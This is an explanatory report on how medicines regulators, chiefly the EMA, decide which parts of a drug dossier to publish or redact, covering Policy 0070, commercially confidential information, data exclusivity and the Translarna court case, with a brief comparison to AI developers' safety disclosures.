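# Publishing Part of a Technical Dossier: What Drug Regulation Shows and How It Could Apply to AI

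## What is partial disclosure, and what does it protect?

Partial disclosure means publishing some of the evidence behind a claim and keeping the rest confidential. It is common where a company has to show that a product is safe, because outsiders want to check the company's reasoning and the company does not want to help its rivals copy the product. Medicines regulators have detailed rules on what to publish and what to withhold. Developers of advanced AI systems now face a similar problem when they publish documents about their models' risks.

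Regulators published clinical data on Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, while its manufacturing process stayed private. In March 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada released the clinical data they had reviewed before authorising the vaccine, as BioPharm International reported in *Clinical Data on Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine Published* (2021). EMA said the package presented interim safety and efficacy results from three clinical studies. When the World Health Organization helped to set up a hub in South Africa to make mRNA vaccines, Moderna did not respond to its requests for help. Afrigen Biologics, a Cape Town company in the hub, took the publicly available mRNA sequence and worked out its own production process, as Meyer reported in *Moderna wouldn't share its vaccine technology* (2022).

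Regulators have disclosed a little more since then. According to EMA's *Transparency* page on COVID-19 medicines, the agency is gradually posting some manufacturing and animal-study documents for the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines, as an exception to its normal practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also released pages from Moderna's American manufacturing file, with many of the figures removed.

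### The dossier and its five modules

A dossier is the full file of evidence a company assembles to show that a product is safe and works as claimed. Until about 2000, a drug company had to arrange this file differently for Europe, Japan and the United States. Regulators then agreed on a single layout, the Common Technical Document. The EU and ten other countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, now accept its electronic version and often require it, according to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a handbook from a professional society for regulatory staff. EMA's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) describes the layout's five modules. Only the first differs from region to region.

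- Module 1 contains administrative papers and prescribing information, such as application forms and the proposed label. Doctors and patients want the label. A competitor would look here for sales volumes by country or for plans to test the drug against another disease, and a counterfeiter would like the exact colours and fonts of the packaging. European regulators list all of these details as possibly confidential in HMA/EMA's *guidance document on the identification of personal data and commercially confidential information* (2024), which EMA wrote with the heads of the national medicines agencies.
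- Module 2 contains the summaries: a short introduction, then overviews of the manufacturing, animal and human evidence. Anyone who has to form a view quickly starts here, whether that is a journalist or an analyst at a rival firm.
- Module 3, "Quality", covers what the medicine consists of and how the company makes it. It includes the production steps, the equipment, the batch sizes, the test methods and the limits that each batch must meet. This is the module a copier wants most. A chemist who doubts that the product is pure, or that one batch matches the next, needs it too.
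- Module 4 contains the laboratory and animal studies, including tests for cancer and for harm to fertility or the foetus. Toxicologists read these for early signs of harm in people. A company working on a similar molecule could learn which doses proved toxic without paying for the studies.
- Module 5 contains the clinical study reports. Each one is a detailed account of a single trial written for regulators, often thousands of pages long with its appendices. Academics who want to re-assess the evidence are among the readers EMA has in mind, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication* page. Competitors could use the same reports to plan their own trials, or to avoid running any.

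### Three uses of released material

A reader can use a page from a dossier to judge the company's claim, copy the product, or win approval for a rival product with the company's data.

Review-enabling material is the information an outsider needs to judge whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence. It includes a trial's protocol, statistical methods and record of side effects. Replication-enabling detail, such as the temperature and reagents of a production step, would let someone else make the product or repeat the method. Approval-enabling data are test results that a competitor could submit to a regulator in place of its own.

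Approval-enabling data can be worth a great deal because they save a competitor the cost of running trials. In a European "informed consent" application, for example, one company lets another rely on its dossier, and the second company may then file only Module 1, according to EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2018). Without the owner's consent, the main obstacle to using the data is data exclusivity, a fixed period during which a regulator may not rely on one company's test data to approve another's product.

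Splitting a dossier would be clerical work if each page served one use. Many pages serve two, and some serve all three.

Moderna's *Specifications* (2025), a page from the file that the FDA released, lists the tests that the finished vaccine must pass, including total RNA content, purity, particle size and the amount of each lipid. It gives the method and internal procedure number for most of them. The requirement for appearance is visible (a white to off-white dispersion that may contain visible particles), but most of the other limits are blank. Reviewers need those limits because passing a test with a generous limit proves little. They can see that Moderna measures purity, but not how impure a batch can be and still ship. A company copying the vaccine wants the same numbers as targets for its own batches, and publishing them for reviewers would reveal them to that company too.

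A clinical study report contains the trial's design and full results, which a reviewer needs to check whether the drug works and a competitor would want to file for its own approval. Redaction, the removal or blacking out of passages before release, is a poor way to protect the report because removing enough to make it useless to a competitor would probably make it useless to the reviewer too. This is one reason the law limits what a regulator may do with the data instead of relying only on secrecy.

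An animal toxicity study can help a rival both get approval and copy the company's work. The rival could use the results in its own application. If it preferred to run its own study, it could follow the methods section, which may name the reagents, equipment and materials of a test that the company developed itself. HMA/EMA count such details among those that may be confidential in Module 4.

How much of a dossier overlaps in this way depends heavily on the module. Companies seem able to justify hiding little of the clinical material on commercial grounds. EMA (2023) found commercial redactions on only 21 pages, or 0.01% of the total, across 46 published procedures for COVID-19 medicines. That figure partly reflects how strictly the agency judges requests for secrecy, and it leaves out passages removed to protect patients' privacy. It also doesn't measure how much approval-enabling data the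 reports contain, which can be a lot even in a report with no redactions. The conflict between letting outsiders judge a product and preventing competitors from copying it is much sharper in Module 3, where the numbers that describe a good product are often needed to make it.

### Trade secrets and other reasons to withhold

A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret. US federal law and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets both also require the owner to take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A purification step that gives a higher yield is a typical example.

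An inventor who patents a process must publish it, and in return can stop others from using it for a limited time. A trade secret stays unpublished and can last indefinitely, but its owner loses the protection once the information becomes public. A company therefore has reason to resist even a small disclosure, because it cannot be reversed. Trade secret protection also does not stop others from reaching the same result independently, so a company that develops its own process, as Afrigen did, has not taken a secret.

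European regulators use a wider category, commercially confidential information (CCI), which is non-public information whose release may harm a company's legitimate economic interests. CCI can cover the terms of a supply contract or a plan to test the drug in children, even though neither explains how to make the product. But a company that proposes a redaction must explain the specific harm that release would cause. EMA gave the phrase "trade secret information", with no further explanation, as an example of an inadequate reason.

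Details are also removed from clinical documents to protect the privacy of trial participants. Names are removed, and dates and places may be removed or made less specific, because a rare disease combined with a small town can be enough to identify someone. A gap in a published trial report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company is keeping a secret.

### Forms of partial release

Owners and regulators can release part of a dossier in several ways, and each leaves the public unable to check something different.

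A summary is a new text that describes the evidence. For example, companies write risk management plans that set out how they will watch for and limit a medicine's harms. EMA says it normally publishes a summary of the plan, but published the full body for COVID-19 medicines. A summary is easy to read and reveals little to anyone who wants to copy the product. However, readers cannot check whether it is faithful, because they cannot see what the writer left out, such as an awkward result.

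An excerpt consists of original documents, or parts of them, without the rest of the file. The 2021 release on Moderna's vaccine, for example, contained clinical reports but no manufacturing module. Readers can check the reasoning within the released part, but not against the missing part. From the trial reports alone, they can see how well the vaccine worked in the trials, but not whether the batches on sale match those the volunteers received. An excerpt can also leave out part of a module. Under its publication policy, EMA releases the body of each clinical study report with three appendices: the protocol, a blank sample of the form used to record patients' data, and the statistical methods. It does not yet publish the datasets that record each patient's results, so readers can follow the analysis but cannot rerun it.

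How much of a dossier to withhold is disputed. The European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA (2024), argued that some sections contain so much confidential material that regulators should consider withholding them entirely. It named all of Module 3 and the summaries of manufacturing and animal evidence in Module 2. That approach would turn many redacted documents into excerpts, and readers would no longer see even the headings of the withheld sections.

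A redacted full document keeps its original order and wording, with gaps that can be uneven. The introduction to Moderna's *Quality Overall Summary* (2025), also from the FDA's release, names all four lipids in the vaccine and gives the concentration of sucrose, but the amount of mRNA in each vial and the batch sizes are missing. The page that should hold the table of ingredients is empty. Most gaps are marked "(b) (4)", the code for the exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act that covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

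Some of these gaps matter more to a reviewer than others. Moderna reported adding microorganisms to the vaccine, which contains no preservative, to see whether they would grow in an opened vial. The study was meant to support a 12-hour limit after the first needle puncture. The words after "selected microorganisms" are missing, so a microbiologist cannot tell from that page whether Moderna chose suitable organisms. The document also states that the company successfully completed its checks of the commercial manufacturing process, but it doesn't show the results. Readers learn what Moderna tested and what it concluded, but they have to trust that the results support the conclusions.

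The last form is confidential access for a chosen reader, usually the regulator. An EMA presentation explains that a document for an EU clinical trial can exist in two versions, a complete one for the regulators' scientific evaluation and one for publication without confidential or personal data. A company can also give an outside expert access under a confidentiality agreement. Confidential access permits the deepest review, since the chosen reader may see every number. Everyone else receives only that reader's conclusion. They cannot repeat the analysis, and often cannot tell whether the reader saw the whole file or asked the right questions. They can assess the reader's competence and independence, and how freely the agreement allows the reader to report bad news.

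### The counterpart in AI

AI developers have no standard dossier, but their information divides along similar lines. Three kinds of document are meant for outside readers. A system card accompanies a new model and summarises how the developer tested it, what the tests found and which safeguards the developer added. A safety framework is a standing policy on how the developer will assess and reduce severe risks, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon. A risk report is the developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Developers have most reason to guard a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone with the hardware run it), the training methods, and the amount of computing power used in training. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the developer Anthropic proposed that the law should require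 the largest companies to publish a framework and system cards. Companies could redact "sensitive information" from the framework, and could redact from system cards whatever could endanger the public or the security of the model. Approval-enabling data have mattered less in AI so far, because developers have mostly released models without needing a regulator's approval. The conflict between judging and copying already exists in AI. A full account of how a developer trained a model to refuse dangerous requests would help a reviewer judge whether the safeguard is sound, but it would also help a competitor build the same one.

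## How do medicines regulators split a dossier into public and confidential parts?

Regulators first decide which kinds of document to publish, then which passages to black out. Most of the protection for confidential information comes from the first decision. EMA makes both decisions under Policy 0070, which it adopted in October 2014 and first used to publish documents two years later.

Before then, outsiders had to ask for documents and sometimes received very little. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, asked EMA for the Swedish regulator's detailed report on rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that later left the market because of depression and suicidal thoughts among its users. EMA sent the report with the equivalent of 61 of its 68 pages blacked out. People can still request individual documents, and must do so for anything Policy 0070 leaves out.

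### Which documents EMA publishes

EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data* (2019) is the revised text of Policy 0070. It covers three kinds of document, which EMA calls clinical reports:

- The clinical overview, from Module 2, is the company's critical analysis of its own evidence, with its conclusions about benefits and risks.
- The clinical summaries, also from Module 2, give the results in detail with less argument.
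- The clinical study reports, from Module 5, come with three of their appendices, including the protocol.

A reader can therefore follow a claim from the overview to the trial behind it. The policy does not cover the manufacturing and animal evidence in Modules 3 and 4, so most of what a copier wants is never considered for redaction. It also excludes medicines authorised by national agencies, applications from before 2015, and post-approval reports of side effects in individual patients. EMA planned to publish patient-level datasets in a second phase but set no date.

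EMA publishes the reports whether or not the medicine was approved, even if the company withdrew its application. A company that intends to apply again can ask EMA to delay publication.

Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen. To download them, users must also give identity details and an address in the EU, either their own or a representative's. The terms of use forbid using the reports to support an application for another medicine anywhere in the world.

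### What counts as confidential

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) starts from the position that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential information (CCI). For information in a clinical report to count as CCI, the company must show both that the information is not public and that releasing it may harm the company's legitimate economic interests. EMA considers the nature of the product, the competition it faces, its approval status in other countries and how novel the clinical programme is.

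In guidance from 2018, EMA listed the items that companies most often tried to hide and that it usually refused to treat as CCI. They include:

- **General information:** study numbers, the countries and number of sites, the names of contractors that worked on the trial, and the titles of standard procedures.
- **Product quality:** the names and functions of excipients (the inactive ingredients), batch numbers, the names of measurement methods, and the temperature and humidity in stability tests.
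- **Laboratory and animal work:** drug concentrations, the upper and lower limits of what a test can measure, and well-known laboratory methods.
- **Clinical work:** the protocol and its amendments, the endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures), the justification for the sample size, the statistical methods, the findings of audits, and side effects. Side effects stay public even if they occurred in a trial for a different disease.

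EMA's reason is that readers need these items to understand the rest of the report. For example, a statistician needs to see how a company handled missing data to tell whether the headline result depends on it. The list is effectively a regulator's definition of review-enabling material for a clinical trial. EMA replaced the guidance in May 2025 but mentioned no revision of the list in its summary of the changes.

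Policy 0070 has its own annex of information that may be CCI, and it partly conflicts with the 2018 guidance's list of information that is not CCI. The annex counts some exploratory objectives as possible CCI. EMA's example is trials of a new anti-inflammatory drug that also measured patients' blood fats. The company wanted the measurements for planning later studies, and a competitor could read them as a clue to a new use for the drug. The 2018 guidance, however, lists exploratory endpoints as not CCI. The annex also allows some of the reasoning behind sample sizes to be confidential, but the guidance does not.

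Companies could redact a passage only if it belonged to one of the annex's types and was absent from the guidance's list, so the guidance considerably narrowed what the annex allowed. Until 2025 they also had to cite the relevant part of the annex for each redaction. EMA has since removed the column for that citation from its form, according to its *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025), so the case for a redaction now depends more on the company's explanation of the harm.

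### From proposal to publication

For a standard application, EMA sends the company an invitation on day 121 of the assessment, well before the approval decision. The invitation includes a list of the documents EMA expects to publish. The company has 14 days to accept the list or object to it, according to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025).

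The company then prepares a copy of each document and highlights the passages it wants to withhold. For a new medicine, this package is due no later than 30 days after the opinion of the CHMP, the EMA committee that recommends whether to approve medicines. Every document with a proposed CCI redaction needs its own justification table. In the 2018 version, each row of the table held:

- the page number and section
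- the exact words the company wanted to remove
- the matching category in the policy's annex (the column EMA has since dropped)
- the company's reasons
- EMA's decision and its explanation, which the agency filled in later.

The company also ticks a box to confirm that it has searched public sources for the information. EMA suggests checking at least the company's own website, trial registries, the scientific literature and the websites of EMA and other regulators. If a document arrives without a table, the agency assumes it contains no CCI redactions and does not check for them.

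EMA's review takes at most 84 days. The company then submits a final version that reflects the agency's decisions, and EMA publishes it within 120 days of the committee's opinion. If the company uses its full 30 days and the review takes the full 84, six days remain before that deadline. EMA's overview page gives a different deadline, 60 days after the European Commission's decision on the medicine. The agency missed the 60-day deadline throughout the first year because it had started with a backlog.

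A company can get an informal view earlier by sending EMA sample pages with draft justifications. If the company and EMA still disagree at the end, the company can ask the EU's General Court to stop publication while the court considers the dispute. EMA meanwhile publishes a version with the company's disputed redactions in place, and replaces it once the court has ruled on that request.

In the published file, a black box with a red "CCI" label marks a commercial redaction, and a light blue box marks a privacy redaction. EMA does not publish the completed justification tables, so outsiders who suspect it allowed too much redaction cannot review the arguments it accepted.

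### One rejected redaction and one acceptable one

EMA publishes examples of justifications that it considers insufficient. In one, a company wanted to withhold its analytical methods because they were its intellectual property and had taken significant time and money to develop. That investment doesn't show what a competitor would gain by reading about the methods. EMA wants to know which assay (laboratory test) the company means, which part of it is confidential, and how publication would do damage. A claim over "the analytical methods" is also too broad, because a method's name and general description are not commercially confidential information (CCI).

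Some of the other examples are worse because the companies wanted to withhold passages that an independent reviewer would probably look for. One company argued that readers might take the information out of context and get a misleading picture of the product's safety. Another wanted to remove safety information because it did not appear in the approved product information.

A company might have an acceptable request for confidentiality if it is testing an approved drug against a second disease and mentions the plan in its clinical overview. Under EMA's guidance, the company has to describe the programme, identify the words that would reveal it, and explain how a reader could learn of the possible new use from them. Saying that it has not yet applied for approval in that disease is not enough. The request also fails if the trial is already on a public registry.

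When a company redacts confidential information, it should remove as little as possible. EMA discourages cutting whole pages or tables if only a few words or figures are confidential. If a measurement is sensitive, the company can replace the number but should keep the unit, so "2.5 mL/kg" becomes "xx mL/kg".

### How many redactions EMA accepted

EMA appears to have published only one annual report on the policy so far, *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018). It covers 54 applications for 50 medicines. Companies proposed 454 redactions of commercially confidential information (CCI), counting a repeated passage once per document, and EMA accepted 24% of them. The accepted redactions affected 134 of 1,308,244 pages, or about one page in 9,800. In 26 of the 54 applications, the company proposed no CCI redactions.

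EMA gives each rejection one or more of five codes. The first-year totals were:

| Code | EMA's reason | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | The information is already public | 172 |
| 02 | It is common knowledge, with nothing innovative in it | 61 |
| 03 | Readers need it to understand the trials, the product or the decision | 57 |
| 04 | The justification is too vague | 216 |
| 05 | The justification does not match the text | 50 |

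The codes add up to more than the 345 rejections because some proposals failed for several reasons. EMA cited the public interest (code 03) in only about one rejection in six. The agency seems seldom to have had to weigh a genuine secret against the public's need to know; far more often, the company had not shown that the information was secret.

Most of the 109 accepted redactions concerned making the product or planning the next one. The largest group, 39, covered the amounts of ingredients, usually excipients. Another 24 hid details of analytical methods, 18 hid development plans, 11 hid contracts with suppliers, and five hid how much the company had paid trial volunteers. Much of this information appeared in clinical documents but would help others replicate the product, and a reviewer can usually judge whether a trial was sound without it. The volunteers' pay is harder to dismiss because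 it could bear on the ethics of the trial.

Companies proposed redacting commercially confidential information in 7 of the 46 COVID-19 procedures that EMA published in 2022, and EMA accepted some of the proposed redactions in 3 of those 7.

EMA's figures don't count any information that companies left out of their clinical study reports. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reported a senior Janssen official's advice that leaving confidential information out of the clinical study report is the safest way to keep it out of EMA's publications. Some of that information may move to parts of the dossier that the agency doesn't publish. How often companies follow the advice is unknown, so a low count of redactions doesn't show that they are open.

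In a submission on Policy 0070, the industry group EFPIA suggested that EMA could review CCI redactions only after someone requested the document. This would save companies and EMA a lot of work, including on reports that few people ever open. But EMA rejected three-quarters of the redactions proposed in the first year. Under EFPIA's system, most of those passages would presumably have stayed redacted until a reader requested the document, without knowing what the passages said.

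EMA also surveyed users of its website in 2017. Of the 131 respondents, 62% worked in or for the pharmaceutical industry and 14% were academic or scientific researchers. The industry users said they wanted to check EMA's requirements, compare themselves with other companies and keep up with competitors. The survey was small and people chose whether to answer, but it suggests that rivals do read the reports. EMA partly intends this, because one aim of the policy is to let all developers learn from past successes and failures. A competitor's interest in a passage is therefore not enough to make it confidential.

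### Privacy redactions

Prescrire called the start of publication a "major advance" but argued that letting companies black out passages had weakened it, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Report Admonishes EMA Efforts to Reform Trial Transparency*. Commercial redactions on 134 pages can hardly have had that effect alone, and companies removed much more on privacy grounds.

The biggest losses were in case narratives, the short accounts of what happened to individual patients, such as those who died or had a serious side effect. Reviewers can use them to judge whether the drug was a likely cause. Companies removed the narratives completely in 27 of the 54 applications and partly in another 11. The remaining 16 had no narratives or no patient identifiers. In 11 applications, companies also redacted side effects throughout the study reports. EMA acknowledged that removing whole narratives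 made the reports less useful.

Companies can also protect participants in less destructive ways. A company can shift all of one participant's dates by the same random number of days, which hides the real dates but keeps the intervals between them. It can also replace an age of 56 with a range of 50 to 60. To decide how much to change, the company can estimate the chance that someone could identify a participant. If several participants share the traits an outsider might know, that chance is 1 divided by the size of the group. EMA recommends a limit of 0.09, so each participant should share those traits with about ten others. Only 4 of the first 54 applications used a numerical estimate.

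EMA has since become stricter. It now says companies must not remove entire narratives by default and should anonymise them instead. A company that needs an exception has to justify it in an anonymisation report, which EMA publishes with the clinical documents, so readers can at least examine the argument for a privacy redaction.

Both kinds of redaction work only if the text is blacked out properly. In 2017 a company sent EMA a file in which the redactions were not locked, and the agency published it with the text underneath still visible. A member of the public reported the mistake the next day. EMA took the file down within 48 hours of publication and judged the risk to patients negligible.

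### Suspension and return

Proactive publication is a policy that an agency can pause, as EMA did. In July 2018 it announced that it would scale back publication in the second half of that year and in 2019 while it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It then suspended publication for all medicines except those for COVID-19. The suspension lasted for years, well beyond the move.

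EMA resumed publication in stages. It began with medicines that contained a new active substance and received a committee opinion from September 2023 onwards, and published the first packages in January 2024. In May 2025 it widened the scope to all new applications, new forms or strengths of existing medicines, and new uses for them. It excludes generics, biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) and hybrid applications, which rely partly on another product's data and partly on new studies. These three groups had made up 15 of the 54 applications in the first year.

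The May 2025 guidance also dealt with a problem that arose with the COVID-19 vaccines. A company may win approval while a trial is still running and neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug. Publishing the interim results could reveal who did and spoil the rest of the trial, so companies can now propose temporary redactions.

The suspension left a gap in the public record. In June 2023, EMA said it was still reviewing what to do about older products and was not asking companies for reports on them. Anyone who wants to examine a medicine from those years may have to request the documents individually.

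### Canada and the United States

Since 2019, Canada's Food and Drug Regulations have provided that clinical information in an application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision. The two exceptions are information that the company did not use to support the drug's proposed use, and descriptions of tests or methods that only the company uses. In practice, these exceptions resemble two of the most common clinical redactions that EMA accepts, for development plans and analytical methods. The main difference is that a Canadian company has to fit its redaction into one of the two exceptions, while a European company can in principle argue that publishing any passage would harm its interests.

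The two regulators share some of the work. They use the same template for anonymisation reports. In a pilot scheme, one agency reviews the redactions for a medicine that both are assessing, and both then publish the result. EMA says each agency still reviews any extra documents that only it received. Sharing the review saves companies some of the effort of preparing two different sets of redactions, but one agency's mistake can end up in both publications.

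After approving a drug, the US FDA posts a package consisting largely of its own reviewers' medical, statistical and chemistry reports, with confidential passages removed. Readers learn how FDA tested the company's claims and where its staff had doubts, but they cannot check a reviewer's summary against the full study report. European readers can make that comparison because EMA publishes the company's clinical reports as well as its own assessment reports. FDA also releases company documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as it did with Moderna's manufacturing file.

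Other regulators publish less of the companies' own evidence. In 2018, EMA described itself as the first medicines regulator to give open access to the clinical data that companies submit. At that time, Japan published a summary of the clinical data for innovative medicines, but not the study reports.

### Manufacturing information

A European who wants to see manufacturing documents normally has to request them. HMA/EMA apply a simple principle to such requests: general information should be public, while detailed information may be confidential. Applied to Module 3, it produces a split like this:

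| Subject | Normally public | May be confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | Their names | Their suppliers |
| Active substance | Its structure | Its impurities and breakdown products |
| Tests on the product | The general type of method | The detailed method and the limits for passing |
| Manufacturing process | A statement that the company has validated it | The details of the validation |
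| Biological production | The type of cell and the principles of purification | The operating settings |

Storage conditions and shelf life are normally public too. Test methods and limits are not treated as confidential if they come from a pharmacopoeia, an official book of standards for medicines, because anyone can look them up.

This line is easy to apply, but it is much less useful to reviewers than the one for clinical reports. For those reports, EMA asks what readers need to understand the evidence. Whether Module 3 information is released depends mostly on how detailed it is, and the details are often the evidence, as with the missing results in Moderna's file. HMA/EMA do allow an agency to consider whether an overriding public interest justifies releasing confidential information, but the person asking would need a more specific argument than a general appeal to transparency.

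### The active substance master file

Sometimes even the company applying for approval does not see the whole dossier. Many drug companies buy the active ingredient from a specialist manufacturer, which has to show the regulator how it makes the ingredient. The manufacturer has good reason not to show its customer, which could start making the ingredient itself or take the instructions to a cheaper supplier.

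An active substance master file divides the documentation for a medicine's active ingredient into two parts. The ingredient's manufacturer gives the open part to its customer, who includes it in the application for the finished medicine. This part must contain enough information for the customer to take responsibility for its product, such as an outline of the production route, the quality limits, the likely impurities and the stability data. The closed part contains the detailed production steps and the evidence that they work reliably. The manufacturer sends it only to the regulator, with a letter allowing the regulator to use the file for that customer's application.

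The regulator assesses both parts together. If it has a question about the closed part, it asks the ingredient manufacturer directly, and the customer does not see the confidential details of the answer. The customer can test each delivery against the agreed limits but must rely on the regulator's judgement that the manufacturing process is sound.

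## What stops a competitor from using published data to win approval?

A generic manufacturer normally wins approval without seeing the original company's trial reports. It files its own manufacturing information and a small study comparing its product with the original. For the animal and clinical evidence, it refers the regulator to the dossier the original company submitted years earlier. The regulator can rely on that dossier without showing it to anyone.

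In this comparison, called a bioequivalence study, a few dozen healthy volunteers typically take both products on separate occasions, and researchers measure how much of the drug reaches the blood and how fast. European and US regulators usually require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' measurements to lie between 80% and 125%. If it does, they infer that the original trials' findings also apply to the generic. Repeating the trials would cost far more and mean giving some patients a placebo when doctors already know that the drug works.

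In a country that has already approved the original drug, a legal rule delays generics by setting when the regulator may start relying on the original's dossier. Keeping the trial reports secret therefore adds little delay.

### When a published report would help

A published report is more useful to a competitor where the regulator has no earlier dossier to rely on. Suppose a company has won approval for a drug in Europe but has not yet applied in another country. A rival that wants to sell the drug there first may have to supply full clinical evidence. It could run its own trials or submit the published European trial report, which the regulator could accept if the country's law does not protect the data.

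PTC Therapeutics, which makes the muscular dystrophy drug Translarna, feared that competitors could use its trial report to win approval for their own versions "in other countries before patent expiration". Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA data transparency regulation upheld in ‘landmark rulings’* (2018) quotes the company's statement.

To win approval using the published report, a rival would still have to work out how to make the drug and show that its version matched the one in the trials. It would probably also need animal studies, which EMA does not publish proactively, and some regulators want the patient-level datasets too. Other regulators approve a generic largely because a bigger agency has approved the original, so the report adds little there. The danger seems greatest in countries where regulators require full trial evidence but accept evidence from another company's trials.

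### Data exclusivity

The main international rule is Article 39.3 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. It covers undisclosed test data that a government requires before approving a medicine or farm chemical containing a new chemical entity, if producing the data took considerable effort. Governments must protect such data against "unfair commercial use". They must also keep the data secret, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they take steps to prevent unfair commercial use. A government can therefore publish trial data without breaching the treaty if it prevents competitors from using them unfairly.

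The treaty does not define "unfair commercial use" or specify how long protection must last. The United States and the EU have long argued that it requires a fixed period of exclusivity. India and several other developing countries have read it more narrowly, as a ban on acts such as obtaining the data dishonestly. The least developed countries do not have to apply the rule to medicines until 2033. Because the treaty refers to "undisclosed" data, a country could also argue that it no longer has to protect a report once Europe has published it.

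Under the EU rules that still apply in December 2026, a generic company cannot rely on the original company's data for eight years after the original drug is approved. It can then apply, but cannot sell its product until ten years after that approval, or eleven if the original company wins approval for an important new use. The United States protects the data for a new chemical drug for five years, or four if the generic company challenges a patent. It protects new trials that support a change to an existing drug for three years, and biological medicines for twelve.

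On 3 December 2026, the EU published a new regulation and directive that revise its protection periods. Most of their provisions will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a paediatric research network. Data exclusivity stays at eight years. The Council of the EU's *The pharma package* explains that the basic period of market protection that follows falls from two years to one, though companies can still earn extensions up to the same overall maximum of eleven years. The European Commission had first proposed substantial cuts to both periods, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Pharma Package*.

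Medicines whose makers apply before the new rules take effect will keep the old protection periods, according to *EU Pharma Package* (2026), an analysis of the near-final text by the law firm Bird & Bird. A drug approved in 2029 on an application from early 2028 could therefore have ten years of protection, until 2039. The reform doesn't change the eight-year period, which is the one that matters for publishing trial reports.

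### Terms of use

Data exclusivity applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it. The ban on regulatory reuse in EMA's terms of use applies worldwide, but it is harder to enforce. The terms bind the person who accepted them. If that person passes the file to a company abroad, EMA would have to discover the leak and find a court willing to act, and the foreign regulator never agreed to the terms. They probably work best against large companies that also do business in Europe, since those companies have the most to lose from an open breach.

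When EMA releases a document in response to an individual request, it tells the requester that access does not give them a licence to reproduce or exploit the contents. PTC argued that EMA, by setting such conditions, admitted that misuse could happen, and pointed out that EMA accepts no responsibility for whether readers obey them. The EU's General Court (2018) thought EMA's position reasonable, because nobody can guarantee that a reader will never misuse data.

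### The timeline for Translarna

PTC's dispute shows how exclusivity and publication overlap. Translarna had "orphan" status because it treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare disease. That status gave it ten years of market exclusivity, during which regulators normally may not approve a similar medicine for the same disease. The dates up to 2018 come from the General Court's judgment, and the two expiry dates are calculated from the day of approval.

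| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | PTC applies for European approval |
| January 2014 | EMA's committee recommends refusal |
| May 2014 | After a re-examination, the committee recommends conditional approval |
| 31 July 2014 | The drug wins conditional approval, and both exclusivity periods begin |
| 29 July 2015 | Another drug company asks EMA for the report of the main trial |
| 25 November 2015 | EMA decides to release the report with some redactions |
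| 9 December 2015 | PTC sues |
| 20 July 2016 | The court suspends the release |
| 5 February 2018 | The General Court rules for EMA |
| 22 January 2020 | The Court of Justice dismisses PTC's appeal |
| July 2022 | Eight years of data exclusivity end |
| July 2024 | Ten years of orphan market exclusivity end |

When PTC finally lost its case, it still had two and a half years of data exclusivity, during which a competitor holding the trial report could not have relied on PTC's data in a European application. It also had four and a half years of market exclusivity, during which a competitor could have sold a similar drug for the same disease only under narrow exceptions. One exception was for a clinically superior drug, but PTC's report could not have shown that a competitor's version was superior.

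Outsiders also had good reason to read the report. The committee had at first found that the drug's benefits did not clearly outweigh its risks, and conditional approval meant that comprehensive data were not yet available. In March 2025 the European Commission declined to renew the approval. The dispute over the report had taken four and a half years from the first request to the final ruling, more than half of the data exclusivity period.

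### What the companies argued, and how the courts answered

The first big cases began in 2013, when AbbVie sued EMA to stop it from releasing trial reports on Humira, an arthritis drug, and InterMune did the same for Esbriet, a lung drug. Rival companies had asked for the documents. In April 2013 the president of the General Court blocked the releases until the court could decide the cases. At this stage a judge mainly considers whether the company has an arguable case and whether release before a ruling would cause irreversible harm, and published documents can't be made secret again. In November the vice-president of the Court of Justice set aside both orders and sent the cases back. AbbVie withdrew in 2014 after agreeing on redactions with EMA. Neither case produced a final ruling on whether trial reports are confidential, so the question remained open until PTC's case.

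PTC asked EMA to keep the whole report secret and refused to propose redactions. It argued that the report would give competitors a "road map" for their own applications, and that the assembled document was worth more than its parts. The General Court replied that the trial followed published guidelines and used widely known methods for recruiting patients and analysing the results. PTC had not shown that anything in its methods was new. EMA had already removed the details most likely to help a rival, such as batch numbers, discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, and the method for measuring the drug's concentration. The report contained nothing on how to make Translarna. A competitor would still have to develop its own product and run its own studies.

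PTC also argued that early release could spoil future patent applications based on the documents, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Companies respond to EMA's efforts to release clinical trial data* (2016). An invention usually has to be new when the inventor applies for a patent. That is a reason to delay or redact the passages that describe an unpatented invention, but not to withhold hundreds of pages about side effects.

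PTC also warned that disclosure could discourage companies from being frank with regulators. Drug companies have limited room to hold back, because they must submit full evidence to get approval. The argument would be stronger where companies submit evidence voluntarily, as AI developers often do.

The judges' answer was weaker on reuse abroad. They called PTC's argument vague and said the company had not shown a real danger in any particular country. They also noted that redacting the measurement method would make a competitor's application harder. But they added that withholding every study because a foreign regulator might accept it would deprive the public of a right under EU law. That reasoning puts the public's right ahead of companies' foreign sales, so it would hold even if some companies did lose sales abroad.

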